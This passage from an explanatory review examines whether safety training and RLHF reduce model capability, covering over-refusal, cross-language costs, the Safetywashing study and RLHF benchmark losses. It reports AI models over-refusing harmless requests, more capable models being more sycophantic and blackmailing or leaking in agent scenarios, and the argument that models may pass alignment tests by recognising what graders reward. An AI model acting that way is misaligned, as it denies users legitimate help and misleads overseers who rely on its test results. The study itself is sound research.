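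The experiments used two open models and 10,000 safety examples. Each model first imitated safe answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The scores below are for the original models, the models after plain safety training, and the models after safety training with projection. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Plain | Projected | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Plain | Projected |
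|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| Broad exam (MMLU) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| Safety (StrongReject) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 |

Projection recovered nearly all of Qwen's lost ability to follow instructions, but Llama remained almost 10 points below its original score. On MMLU, Qwen did slightly worse with projection than without it. The method protects only the skills whose gradients it estimates. When the researchers used the truthfulness gradient alone in a related experiment, SimpleQA scores recovered but instruction following got worse. Projection also slows development, because the imitation stage of training took 2 hours 56 minutes with it and 1 hour 49 minutes without it.

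Removing every part of a safety update that affects a protected skill also discards changes that would have improved the skill. Sun and colleagues remove only the part that conflicts with it. They report that models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters became safer without losing general reasoning ability. But their method also trains the models on mathematics and coding problems at the same time, which could hide a loss caused by the safety training. A baseline trained on the same problems with the same compute would show whether it does. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another remedy, which freezes the weights most critical to reasoning so that safety training can't change them.

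### Refusing harmless requests

None of these reasoning scores count the harmless requests that a model refuses. This over-refusal makes a model less useful even if it could have answered correctly. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process because the request contains the word "kill", when the user only wants to stop a computer program.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the five original models refused at most 0.5% of the harmless prompts in the WildBenign test set. After OPSA, they refused between 8% and 21%. Qwen3-1.7B had the highest refusal rate, even though it was one of the two models whose reasoning scores had improved.

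Some of this loss of capability may come from the goal of safety itself. If a model can't tell a dangerous request from a similar harmless one, it must either refuse both or answer both. Making it more cautious then reduces harmful answers but also makes it refuse more harmless requests. This happened with Qwen3-1.7B, where OPSA produced fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe (3.9% against 13.8%) but refused more WildBenign prompts (20.8% against 7.6%). In Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA improved on ThinkSafe in both respects, so the model had become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, a capability that makes a model both safer and more useful.

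### Unequal costs across languages

Alignment may also reduce helpfulness more in some languages than in others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, gave four large open models harmless requests that look dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each model's answer or that of an "unaligned" version was more helpful. They measured the safety cost in each language by the unaligned version's win rate.

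On average, this drop was 19.3 percentage points larger in the other languages than in English for Gemma-3, and 10.9 points larger for Qwen2.5. It was about the same for Llama 3.3 (0.6 points larger), and 10.3 points smaller for Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that often fails to take effect outside English. Refusals explained much of the drop on the hardest prompts. On easier prompts, the safety-trained models usually answered, but often with fewer practical steps or a narrower range of information.

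The developers haven't published versions of these models without safety training, so the experiment approximated them with "abliterated" copies, whose weights have been edited to remove a single direction associated with refusal. This edit may leave other effects of safety training in place and damage unrelated skills. The edited Gemma-3 scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower than the original on ordinary tests in the six languages, which would make safety training appear to reduce capability less than it does.

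A worse result in other languages than in English also doesn't necessarily mean that safety training made the model less helpful in those languages. A win rate of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful. Gemma-3's unaligned version won only about 17.5% of the time in English and 37% in the other languages, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version in both. The evidence for a gap between languages is stronger than the evidence for an overall loss of helpfulness, but the gap seems to come mainly from the models' reactions to apparent danger. On ordinary requests that don't look dangerous, it shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5.

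Yoon and colleagues also trained a matched pair of models from the same pretrained Qwen3-8B. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One was then trained on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. In English, the model without safety data won 57.9% of the time, a modest net loss from the safety data. In the other languages tested, it won only 41.6% of the time. This matches the pattern in the released Qwen3 model, but it can't confirm the opposite pattern in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

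### Safety or the training method?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. The newer experiments support the second position. Fu and colleagues used the same starting models and collection of prompts but changed the training method, which reduced the average reasoning loss from 3.5 points to 0.4 while making the models safer. Safety itself therefore could not have caused the larger loss, and most of the measured loss in reasoning seems to come from crude training.

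The remaining trade-offs are harder to classify. The small loss in mathematics may disappear with better methods, or it may be part of what Young calls the irreducible tax. Over-refusal depends on how well a model can recognise harmful intent, and some requests don't contain enough information for anyone to judge. A student and a poisoner can ask a chemistry question in the same words. To withhold dangerous details from the poisoner, a safe model must also withhold them from the student, so better training can't eliminate over-refusal entirely.

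Researchers have yet to run a comparison that would help settle how much of the reasoning loss is due to safety. They could train one copy of a reasoning model on short refusals of harmful requests, as Huang and colleagues did, and another on equally short answers to harmless questions. A third copy would train on ordinary reasoning problems with the same amount of computation. If the first two copies lost the same amount of reasoning ability relative to the third, the short answers would be the cause. If the first lost more than the second, the extra loss would come from learning to refuse. A fourth copy, trained to refuse using its own outputs until it was as safe as the first, would show how much of that extra loss a better method can avoid. The test should measure refusals of harmless requests in several languages as well as reasoning scores. Repeating it on larger models would show whether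 the remaining loss shrinks with size, as Young's theory predicts for skills unrelated to safety.

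## The view that the two only appear to rise together

A third group of researchers doubts the safety scores that both earlier views largely accept. They argue that many safety benchmarks partly test knowledge and reasoning, so a more capable model scores higher even if nobody has worked on its safety. Safety and capability then appear to rise together because the tests for each partly measure the same abilities.

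### The method of *Safetywashing*

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this suspicion on 26 chat models and 27 base models (pretrained but not post-trained). All were open models with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters.

They first collected every model's results on twelve ordinary capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with more spread-out scores wouldn't count for more.

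They then reduced the twelve results to one number by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If wⱼ is the weight on test j, the capability score of model i is:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ Bᵢⱼ

Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the sum works much like an average. It captured 70.8% of the variation in test results among chat models and 78.3% among base models. On a scale where 0 is the average, the best chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85 and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56.

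Finally, Ren and colleagues took the same models' results on each safety benchmark, reversed any scale on which a higher number meant a less safe model, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability. They treat any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, have a correlation of 0.815.

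The table shows a selection of their results. A positive number means that more capable models scored as safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Bias, when the text contains the answer | BBQ, unambiguous | 0.77 | 0.84 |
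| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Bias, when the text does not contain the answer | BBQ, ambiguous | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 | −0.54 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.66 |
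| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.89 | −0.91 |

The two calibration rows use accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam, in place of the combined capability score.

In chat models, TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability about as closely as SAT scores do with ACT scores. Their correlation with training compute is 0.83, so a developer can expect a better score from a larger training run without doing any work on truthfulness. Models with more compute may also have received more alignment training, but that would not explain the correlation of 0.70 among base models.

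Scores for how much people like a model's answers also rose with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which uses a language model in place of human judges, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote. This weakens the argument from usefulness. People prefer a more capable assistant, so a high preference score doesn't show that alignment made the assistant better.

The results for ethics depend on what the benchmark measures. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a wrong act, which it can learn from reading. The sycophancy test measures how a model behaves when a user has a preferred answer. More capable models knew more about ethics and were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest a rough distinction between what a model knows and how it tends to behave, but they warn against relying on it without measuring.

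A single benchmark can contain both kinds of result. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. The unambiguous items include the answer in the text, so they mostly test reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on these items as a safety measure.

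The misuse result is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more about everything knows more about pathogens. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

### Two measures of calibration

The calibration rows show how two measures of nearly the same property can give opposite impressions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If c is the confidence and a(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

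Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, contains no comparison with confidence, and for a model that is usually right it shrinks as accuracy rises. Consider three invented models that each report the same confidence for every answer:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
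|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 80% | 95% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |

Models A and B are perfectly calibrated and C is not, but C has the best Brier score because it is the most accurate. RMS calibration error is the square root of the Brier score's calibration term alone, so it is 0 for A and B and 0.15 for C.

The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating one model, because accuracy then stays nearly the same. Across different models, it mostly measures accuracy. Ren and colleagues found the same contrast in image classifiers, where the correlation with accuracy was 0.99 for the Brier score and 0.15 for calibration error. They say the choice of dataset made little difference, but on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation for calibration error in chat models was 0.48, which is above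 their threshold for a low correlation. Calibration error may therefore not be entirely separate from capability either.

### What follows from a high correlation

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined allow safetywashing, in which a developer presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. They want people who create new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores correlate with capability. They also want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models grow, and to leave the rest to scaling.

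A high correlation means that a difference in TruthfulQA scores between two models can't show whether anyone's safety work succeeded, though truthfulness still matters. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

Even when scores on a benchmark depend heavily on general capability, researchers can still use it fairly by testing the same model before and after safety training. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that researchers would keep doing it. Early work on how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures used scores that controlled for general ability, but later work drifted back to unadjusted scores.

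The study also cannot distinguish mismeasurement from complementarity. If honesty really did make models more capable, the correlation would be just as high. To show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, a sceptic has to examine the benchmark itself, such as the wording of BBQ's questions or the algebra of the Brier score. An intervention would provide better evidence, but the study contains none.

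### Later models

The models in *Safetywashing* are now more than two years old. The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026). They ran 53 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, on 56 benchmarks, and dropped eight of the benchmarks because their rankings were unreliable. They checked whether tests of the same property rank models in the same order.

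Capability tests usually correlate with one another, but safety tests often don't. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were slightly more closely related to capability tests than to tests of other safety properties. The gap in average correlation strength, ignoring whether correlations were positive or negative, was 0.04 among models from before October 2024 and 0.06 among later ones. The privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks had strong negative correlations with capability.

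BBQ is a clearer case because models' accuracy on it was more closely related to their reasoning scores than to their results on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

They also found that scores can rise together when tests share a scoring format. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used a language model as the grader tended to rank models similarly, whatever their subject. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did. Some apparent links between safety and capability, or between two safety properties, may therefore come from how the tests are graded.

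The experiment shows that safety training can break the link between a model's capability and its WMDP score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. This scoring made a capable model appear ignorant of dangerous subjects, which is roughly how its developer would want it to appear to a malicious user.

For agents, the relationship between capability and safety depends on which kind of safety a test covers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability by combining scores on two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, the combined score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks for a shop, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. In an expanded sample of about 40 models,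 the last two correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, though either change could be due to chance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

Wang and colleagues give a good reason to distrust such correlations in small samples. With seven models, they found what looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless agent behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *Safetywashing* uses a larger sample of 26 chat models, but many belong to the same few families, so they provide less evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

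Wang and colleagues also compared developers after adjusting for capability. Differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the remaining variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. The comparison is limited because knowledge exams miss much of what makes an agent capable, and each developer contributed only a few models. Still, the result suggests that some safety properties depend heavily on developers' choices and do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

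### Why better measures may be hard to find

Fixing the problem may take more than better benchmarks. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post on LessWrong, suggests this will be difficult because general capability helps a model with almost any training objective, but alignment does not. Mistaken labels, bugs and strategies nobody considered always make training environments differ from what their designers intended. Learning to cope with these surprises still makes a model more capable, but it doesn't make the model more honest.

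Testing has a similar asymmetry. A model must be good at mathematics to solve hard problems with checked answers, and even cheating a well-made checker takes skill. Scores on such tasks therefore track general capability fairly well, even when the checking is imperfect. But a capable model can score high on honesty or kindness just by working out what the graders want. According to this argument, nothing easy to measure tracks general alignment as closely as checked mathematics tracks capability.

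Mistakes in a model's skills also tend to produce results that are obviously wrong. If a model has learned a wrong rule for converting units, it will sooner or later calculate that a bridge weighs a few kilograms, and it can then look for the error. It gets no such warning when it has learned to flatter, because the flattery pleases people.

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best results on both capability and alignment tests. That model is almost certainly capable. It may do well on the alignment tests because it is aligned, or because it is good at recognising what the tests reward. The developer reports higher scores on both kinds of test in either case.

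The claim that nothing easy to measure tracks general alignment is too broad to accept without evidence. Wang and colleagues found that models that completed fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm, a test of agents, also resisted jailbreaks better in a separate test. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for capability, but the uncertainty range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to carry out harmful requests, so the result is evidence of one measurable safety property, not a general one. Jagadeesh and colleagues came closer to finding a general property. After they removed the part of the results related to capability, OpenAI's alignment tests still had a common factor. A sceptic can reply that this factor may be skill at recognising tests, which an exam score doesn't capture.

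Some researchers are trying to build the missing measure. *Towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science*, another LessWrong post, proposes a way to score progress in auditing, the search for hidden misbehaviour in a model. Its author agrees with a critic that bad metrics are worse than none, but thinks this one could be good if researchers develop it properly.

### If scale improves a property, is that a problem?

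A commenter on *Alignment and capabilities*, an EA Forum post, replies to the sceptics that GPT-4 did what users wanted more often than GPT-3, mainly because OpenAI used more compute. If alignment means following the user's intent, then more compute improved alignment. Users benefit from a more truthful model whether the improvement came from a safety team's work or from more compute.

Ren and colleagues could accept all of this. They object to how credit is assigned and how safety researchers spend their time. They add that overall risk may not fall, because the increase in scale that makes a model more truthful also gives it more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Whether the larger model is safer on balance depends on what people can do with it and how well its safeguards work, which a truthfulness score doesn't measure.

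### Where sceptics and optimists expect different results

Suppose researchers train a model to be less sycophantic, keep total compute the same, and use a measure of sycophancy that extra knowledge can't improve. If alignment makes models more capable, scores on unrelated capability tests should rise. The sceptics expect them to stay about the same. Either result fits strict complementarity, which requires only that capability doesn't fall, so the sceptics are disputing the stronger claim that alignment makes models more capable. In OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, the specially trained model did better at software engineering, which is evidence against their view unless something else in the added conversations caused the gain.

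The sceptics predict that when a developer adds compute but no alignment work, knowledge-heavy scores such as TruthfulQA and ETHICS will rise while sycophancy and the potential for misuse get worse. The 2024 results fit this prediction. So do the results on MASK, where Ren and colleagues found that models with more training compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Optimists can accept these results if they claim only that alignment training improves capability, but not if they claim that alignment is the same thing as capability, because the more capable models should then have been more honest.

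Finally, the sceptics expect the link to weaken as developers train models harder to raise a score. Researchers have seen something similar with reward models, whose ratings can keep rising after human judges stop preferring the answers.

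## What training on human preferences does to test scores

RLHF has the longest record of capability tests before and after training of any alignment method, and the early results seem to contradict one another. Anthropic found that alignment training lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. OpenAI found that scores clearly fell in one large model and barely changed in the next.

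### The early results

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a milder method than RLHF, putting a 4,600-word prompt before each request. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. It lowered smaller models' scores on two Python coding tests but raised those of the two largest models, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. It also slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, regardless of model size. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive training might still reduce performance.

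A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Paid workers chatted with a model and compared two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained the reward model on both kinds of choice.

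Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. When the prompt contained no worked examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on every test except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. They called these gains "alignment bonuses". When the prompt did contain worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before RLHF.

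OpenAI's results from the same year were less favourable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company made InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked outputs to train a reward model for RLHF. People strongly preferred the resulting model to GPT-3, but it scored lower on several public benchmarks. A second version, also trained on ordinary pretraining text during RLHF, recovered much of the loss. The table compares the 175-billion-parameter versions. "Mixed" means RLHF with pretraining text, and higher scores are better.

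| Test | No examples: GPT-3 | RLHF | Mixed | With examples: GPT-3 | RLHF | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Whether a text supports a claim (RTE) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

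RLHF alone lowered four of these five scores, including SQuADv2 by more than 20 points. It raised the fifth, RTE, by 14 points when the prompt contained no examples.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average of 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and concludes that the training did not substantially change the model's capability. Some individual scores changed much more than the average, with AP Chemistry gaining 13 points and AP Microeconomics losing 13. Overall, thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell. Some of these changes are probably noise, since many of the exams are short. On the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, the rise from 20% to 32% is three more correct answers.

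### Why the results differ

Size explains part of the disagreement. Larger models tend to forget less when they learn something new, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this is why their large models kept their skills. But they collected their preference data with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited small models badly. They also listed the answer options in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Size can't explain all of the disagreement, because InstructGPT was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model and some of its scores still fell.

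The choice of tests matters too. Anthropic's average relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison used only multiple-choice questions. InstructGPT's worst losses were in reading and translation, where the model writes an answer and a program compares it with a reference. The reading tests SQuADv2 and DROP use F1 scores, which reward words shared with the reference and penalise extra ones. If the reference answer is "25 to 44", a correct ten-word sentence gets only about half marks. A model that has learned to answer in full sentences can therefore lose points even if it reads just as well as before, although nobody has measured how much of InstructGPT's loss came from this.

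Learning a skill also differs from making an existing one easier to use. A pretrained model may be able to answer a question but continue the text with more questions, as internet quizzes often do. Worked examples in the prompt lead it to answer instead, and RLHF builds the same habit into its weights. If RLHF mainly makes existing skills easier to use, it should help most when the prompt has no examples and make little difference when examples are included.

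Anthropic's results fit this prediction. Its large models' gains from RLHF disappeared when the prompt included examples, and on the coding test HumanEval, a base model with a suitable prompt scored slightly higher than the RLHF model. GPT-4's exam prompts also contained worked examples, so RLHF had little left to add. The prediction also holds for human preferences. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. RLHF does help a user who types a bare question, but this is weaker evidence that alignment makes a model more capable, because a developer could get much of the same improvement with a good prompt.

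Comparing scores with and without examples also helps to identify real losses. The mixed version of InstructGPT lost 12 points on DROP without examples but only 2 with them, so it could still do most of the task. The version trained with RLHF alone was still 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 with examples, which looks more like forgetting, or a new habit strong enough to override the examples.

Finally, the developers trained on different data. InstructGPT's training prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and about 57% were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% involved classification or question answering, which most public benchmarks test. A model that specialises in what customers request may therefore be a better product even if it scores lower on a benchmark.

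### Two ways to reduce the loss

The mixed version of InstructGPT works by adding a term to the training objective. If x is a prompt, y is an answer and π is the model in training, RLHF tries to maximise:

reward(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + γ log π(pretraining text)

The middle term penalizes the model for drifting from π₀, the model RLHF started from. The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. That text includes translations, articles and arguments, so an update that damages the skills needed to predict them now lowers the objective.

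Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger drift penalty as an alternative to adding pretraining text, using their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. Adding pretraining text restored both scores and reduced the reward only slightly. One plausible reason the penalty failed is that it is computed only on answers to customers' prompts, which rarely require the skills at risk.

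Mixing roughly doubled the length of RLHF training, but training the largest InstructGPT model this way still took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Mixing also slightly reduced RLHF's gains on TruthfulQA. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75% with RLHF alone, and to 69% with mixing.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each of many rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model chose the best, and the model trained on that answer. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. The paper's method for reducing these losses needs no extra training.

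They then averaged the weights of the models before and after RLHF. The new model's weights are (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where θ₀ is the weights before RLHF, θ is the weights after, and α is between 0 and 1. Averaging kept more reward for a given loss of skill than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including stopping RLHF early and penalising changes to the weights.

Averaging the old and new models works better than stopping training early, which is odd because both methods produce a model partway between the two. Lin and colleagues' explanation relies on features, the patterns a model uses to make a decision. One model might recognise a dog by its shape and another by its fur. Each feature sometimes fails, but two different ones seldom fail together, so a model that combines them is more reliable. In their simplified theory, two models for similar tasks use n features each and have m in common.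 Averaging multiplies the quantity that determines accuracy by √(2n/(n + m)), which is about 1.41 if the models share no features and 1 if they share all of them.

The theory predicts that averaging won't help with unrelated tasks. Language tasks have the most in common in a model's early layers, which handle basics such as word meaning, so averaging should help most there. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved.

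Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version with separate averaging ratios for the early, middle and late layers. Applied to Zephyr-7B-β, an open model that other developers had trained on preferences, it raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are relative to the model after preference training, and Lin and colleagues say that some of the tax remains. Averaging also did better than OpenAI's method of adding pretraining text on two of three benchmarks. But they had only enough computation to revisit about 0.01% of the original text, so the comparison may understate what mixing can do.

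### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

More recent work suggests that some of the damage comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some copies learned by imitating example answers, and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the model learned a new task through reinforcement learning, but fell when it learned by imitation, most sharply in mathematics.

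To find out why, the researchers built a toy task in which a small network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit that was also odd or also even. For a picture of a 4, both "4" and "8" are correct. A network that learns from examples has to adopt the answers in those examples, even if it already tended to give other correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely, so the network changes less.

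The researchers measured this change by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each answer on the new task. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task, whichever training method they used, and 71% in the language models. When they worked out the correct answers closest to what the network already tended to produce and trained it to imitate those, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how much the model changes, and training a model on its own answers tends to keep that change small. The on-policy method of Fu and colleagues, which reduced the reasoning loss from safety training, has the same advantage.

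In the InstructGPT experiments, imitation training and RLHF both lowered GPT-3's score on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, but which lowered it more depended on the model's size. With 1.3 billion parameters and no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 52.0, a model trained only to imitate contractors' answers scored 36.9, and the RLHF model scored 45.4. In the largest version, GPT-3 scored 64.3, the imitation model scored 57.7, and the RLHF model scored 43.7.

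RLHF may behave differently because a reward for human approval has no natural stopping point. A correct answer to a sum earns the full reward, but an essay can always score a little higher. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times the divergence. If forgetting rises in step with divergence here too, the last gains in reward reduce capability the most. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test rewards based on human preferences, and they say it is unknown whether the pattern holds in frontier models.

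### Less varied answers

Test scores can also stay the same while a model's answers become more alike. Suppose someone asks ten times for a café name. A pretrained model might suggest ten different names, some of them bad, while a post-trained model might repeat the same three good ones. A test that scores one answer per question doesn't measure this loss of variety, but someone looking for ideas will notice it.

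*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked this loss across 13 models and 15 tasks, using Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy after each stage of post-training. In the reasoning models, variety fell more when they were trained to imitate narrow examples of step-by-step reasoning. The larger drop in the ordinary chat models came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The effect of the same method depended on the data used in earlier training, so preference training does not reduce variety by a fixed amount. The loss was in the models' weights and was not caused by having them reason before answering.

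Less variety does not always reduce capability. When Anthropic's researchers gave models up to 100 attempts at each coding problem and chose the best sampling settings for each model, the RLHF model did better than the base model, even with all 100 attempts. They had worried that less variety would hurt here, because extra attempts don't help if the model repeats the same wrong idea. Losing variety is more likely to matter in tasks where people want a range of answers, such as brainstorming, writing fiction and simulating a population's survey responses.

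*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested something close to that last use by measuring how well models predict people's behaviour. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, with an effect size of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. But the difference grew over successive generations of Qwen models, even as the base models got better at the task. One possible explanation is loss of variety. If that were the only cause, a post-trained model's most likely answer should still match people's choices as often as before.

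### How much of this is about safety?

InstructGPT is the best-known example of an alignment tax, but its developers did not train it to refuse harmful requests. The training put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful, and the model usually complied. When told to be biased, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. Its benchmark scores therefore fell because it was trained to please users, and the drop can't be used to estimate how much training a model to be harmless would lower its scores.

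Anthropic's gains are ambiguous for the opposite reason. Its RLHF models learned helpfulness and harmlessness together, even though the two conflict. Reward models trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at picking the reply that was better on the other. Because the RLHF models learned both, their results can't settle the earlier objection that RLHF's capability gains come only from its helpfulness ratings.

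The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness seems to weaken as models get larger. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest. Larger models are probably better at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones, so they can apply a different standard to each. But these figures cover only the reward model's judgment of answers and don't measure how well the finished assistant solves problems.

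To test whether harmlessness training lowers test scores, researchers would need to train three copies of the same pretrained model on the same helpfulness comparisons, then give each an equal number of additional comparisons. The first copy's would be about helpfulness, the second's about harmlessness, and the third's about something neutral, such as layout. Without the third copy, a lower score for the second than the first might only mean that extra helpfulness data is unusually useful. The researchers would also need to test the copies with and without worked examples, to separate lost skills from changed habits, and repeat the experiment at several model sizes.

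Since 2022, Anthropic has had most of what it needs to measure how harmlessness training affects test scores. Bai and colleagues trained some models to be only helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes Anthropic's method for replacing human judgements of harm with a model's, also reports training both kinds. But Bai and colleagues compared the two kinds mainly by which answers workers preferred, and their main capability results are for models trained to be both helpful and harmless.

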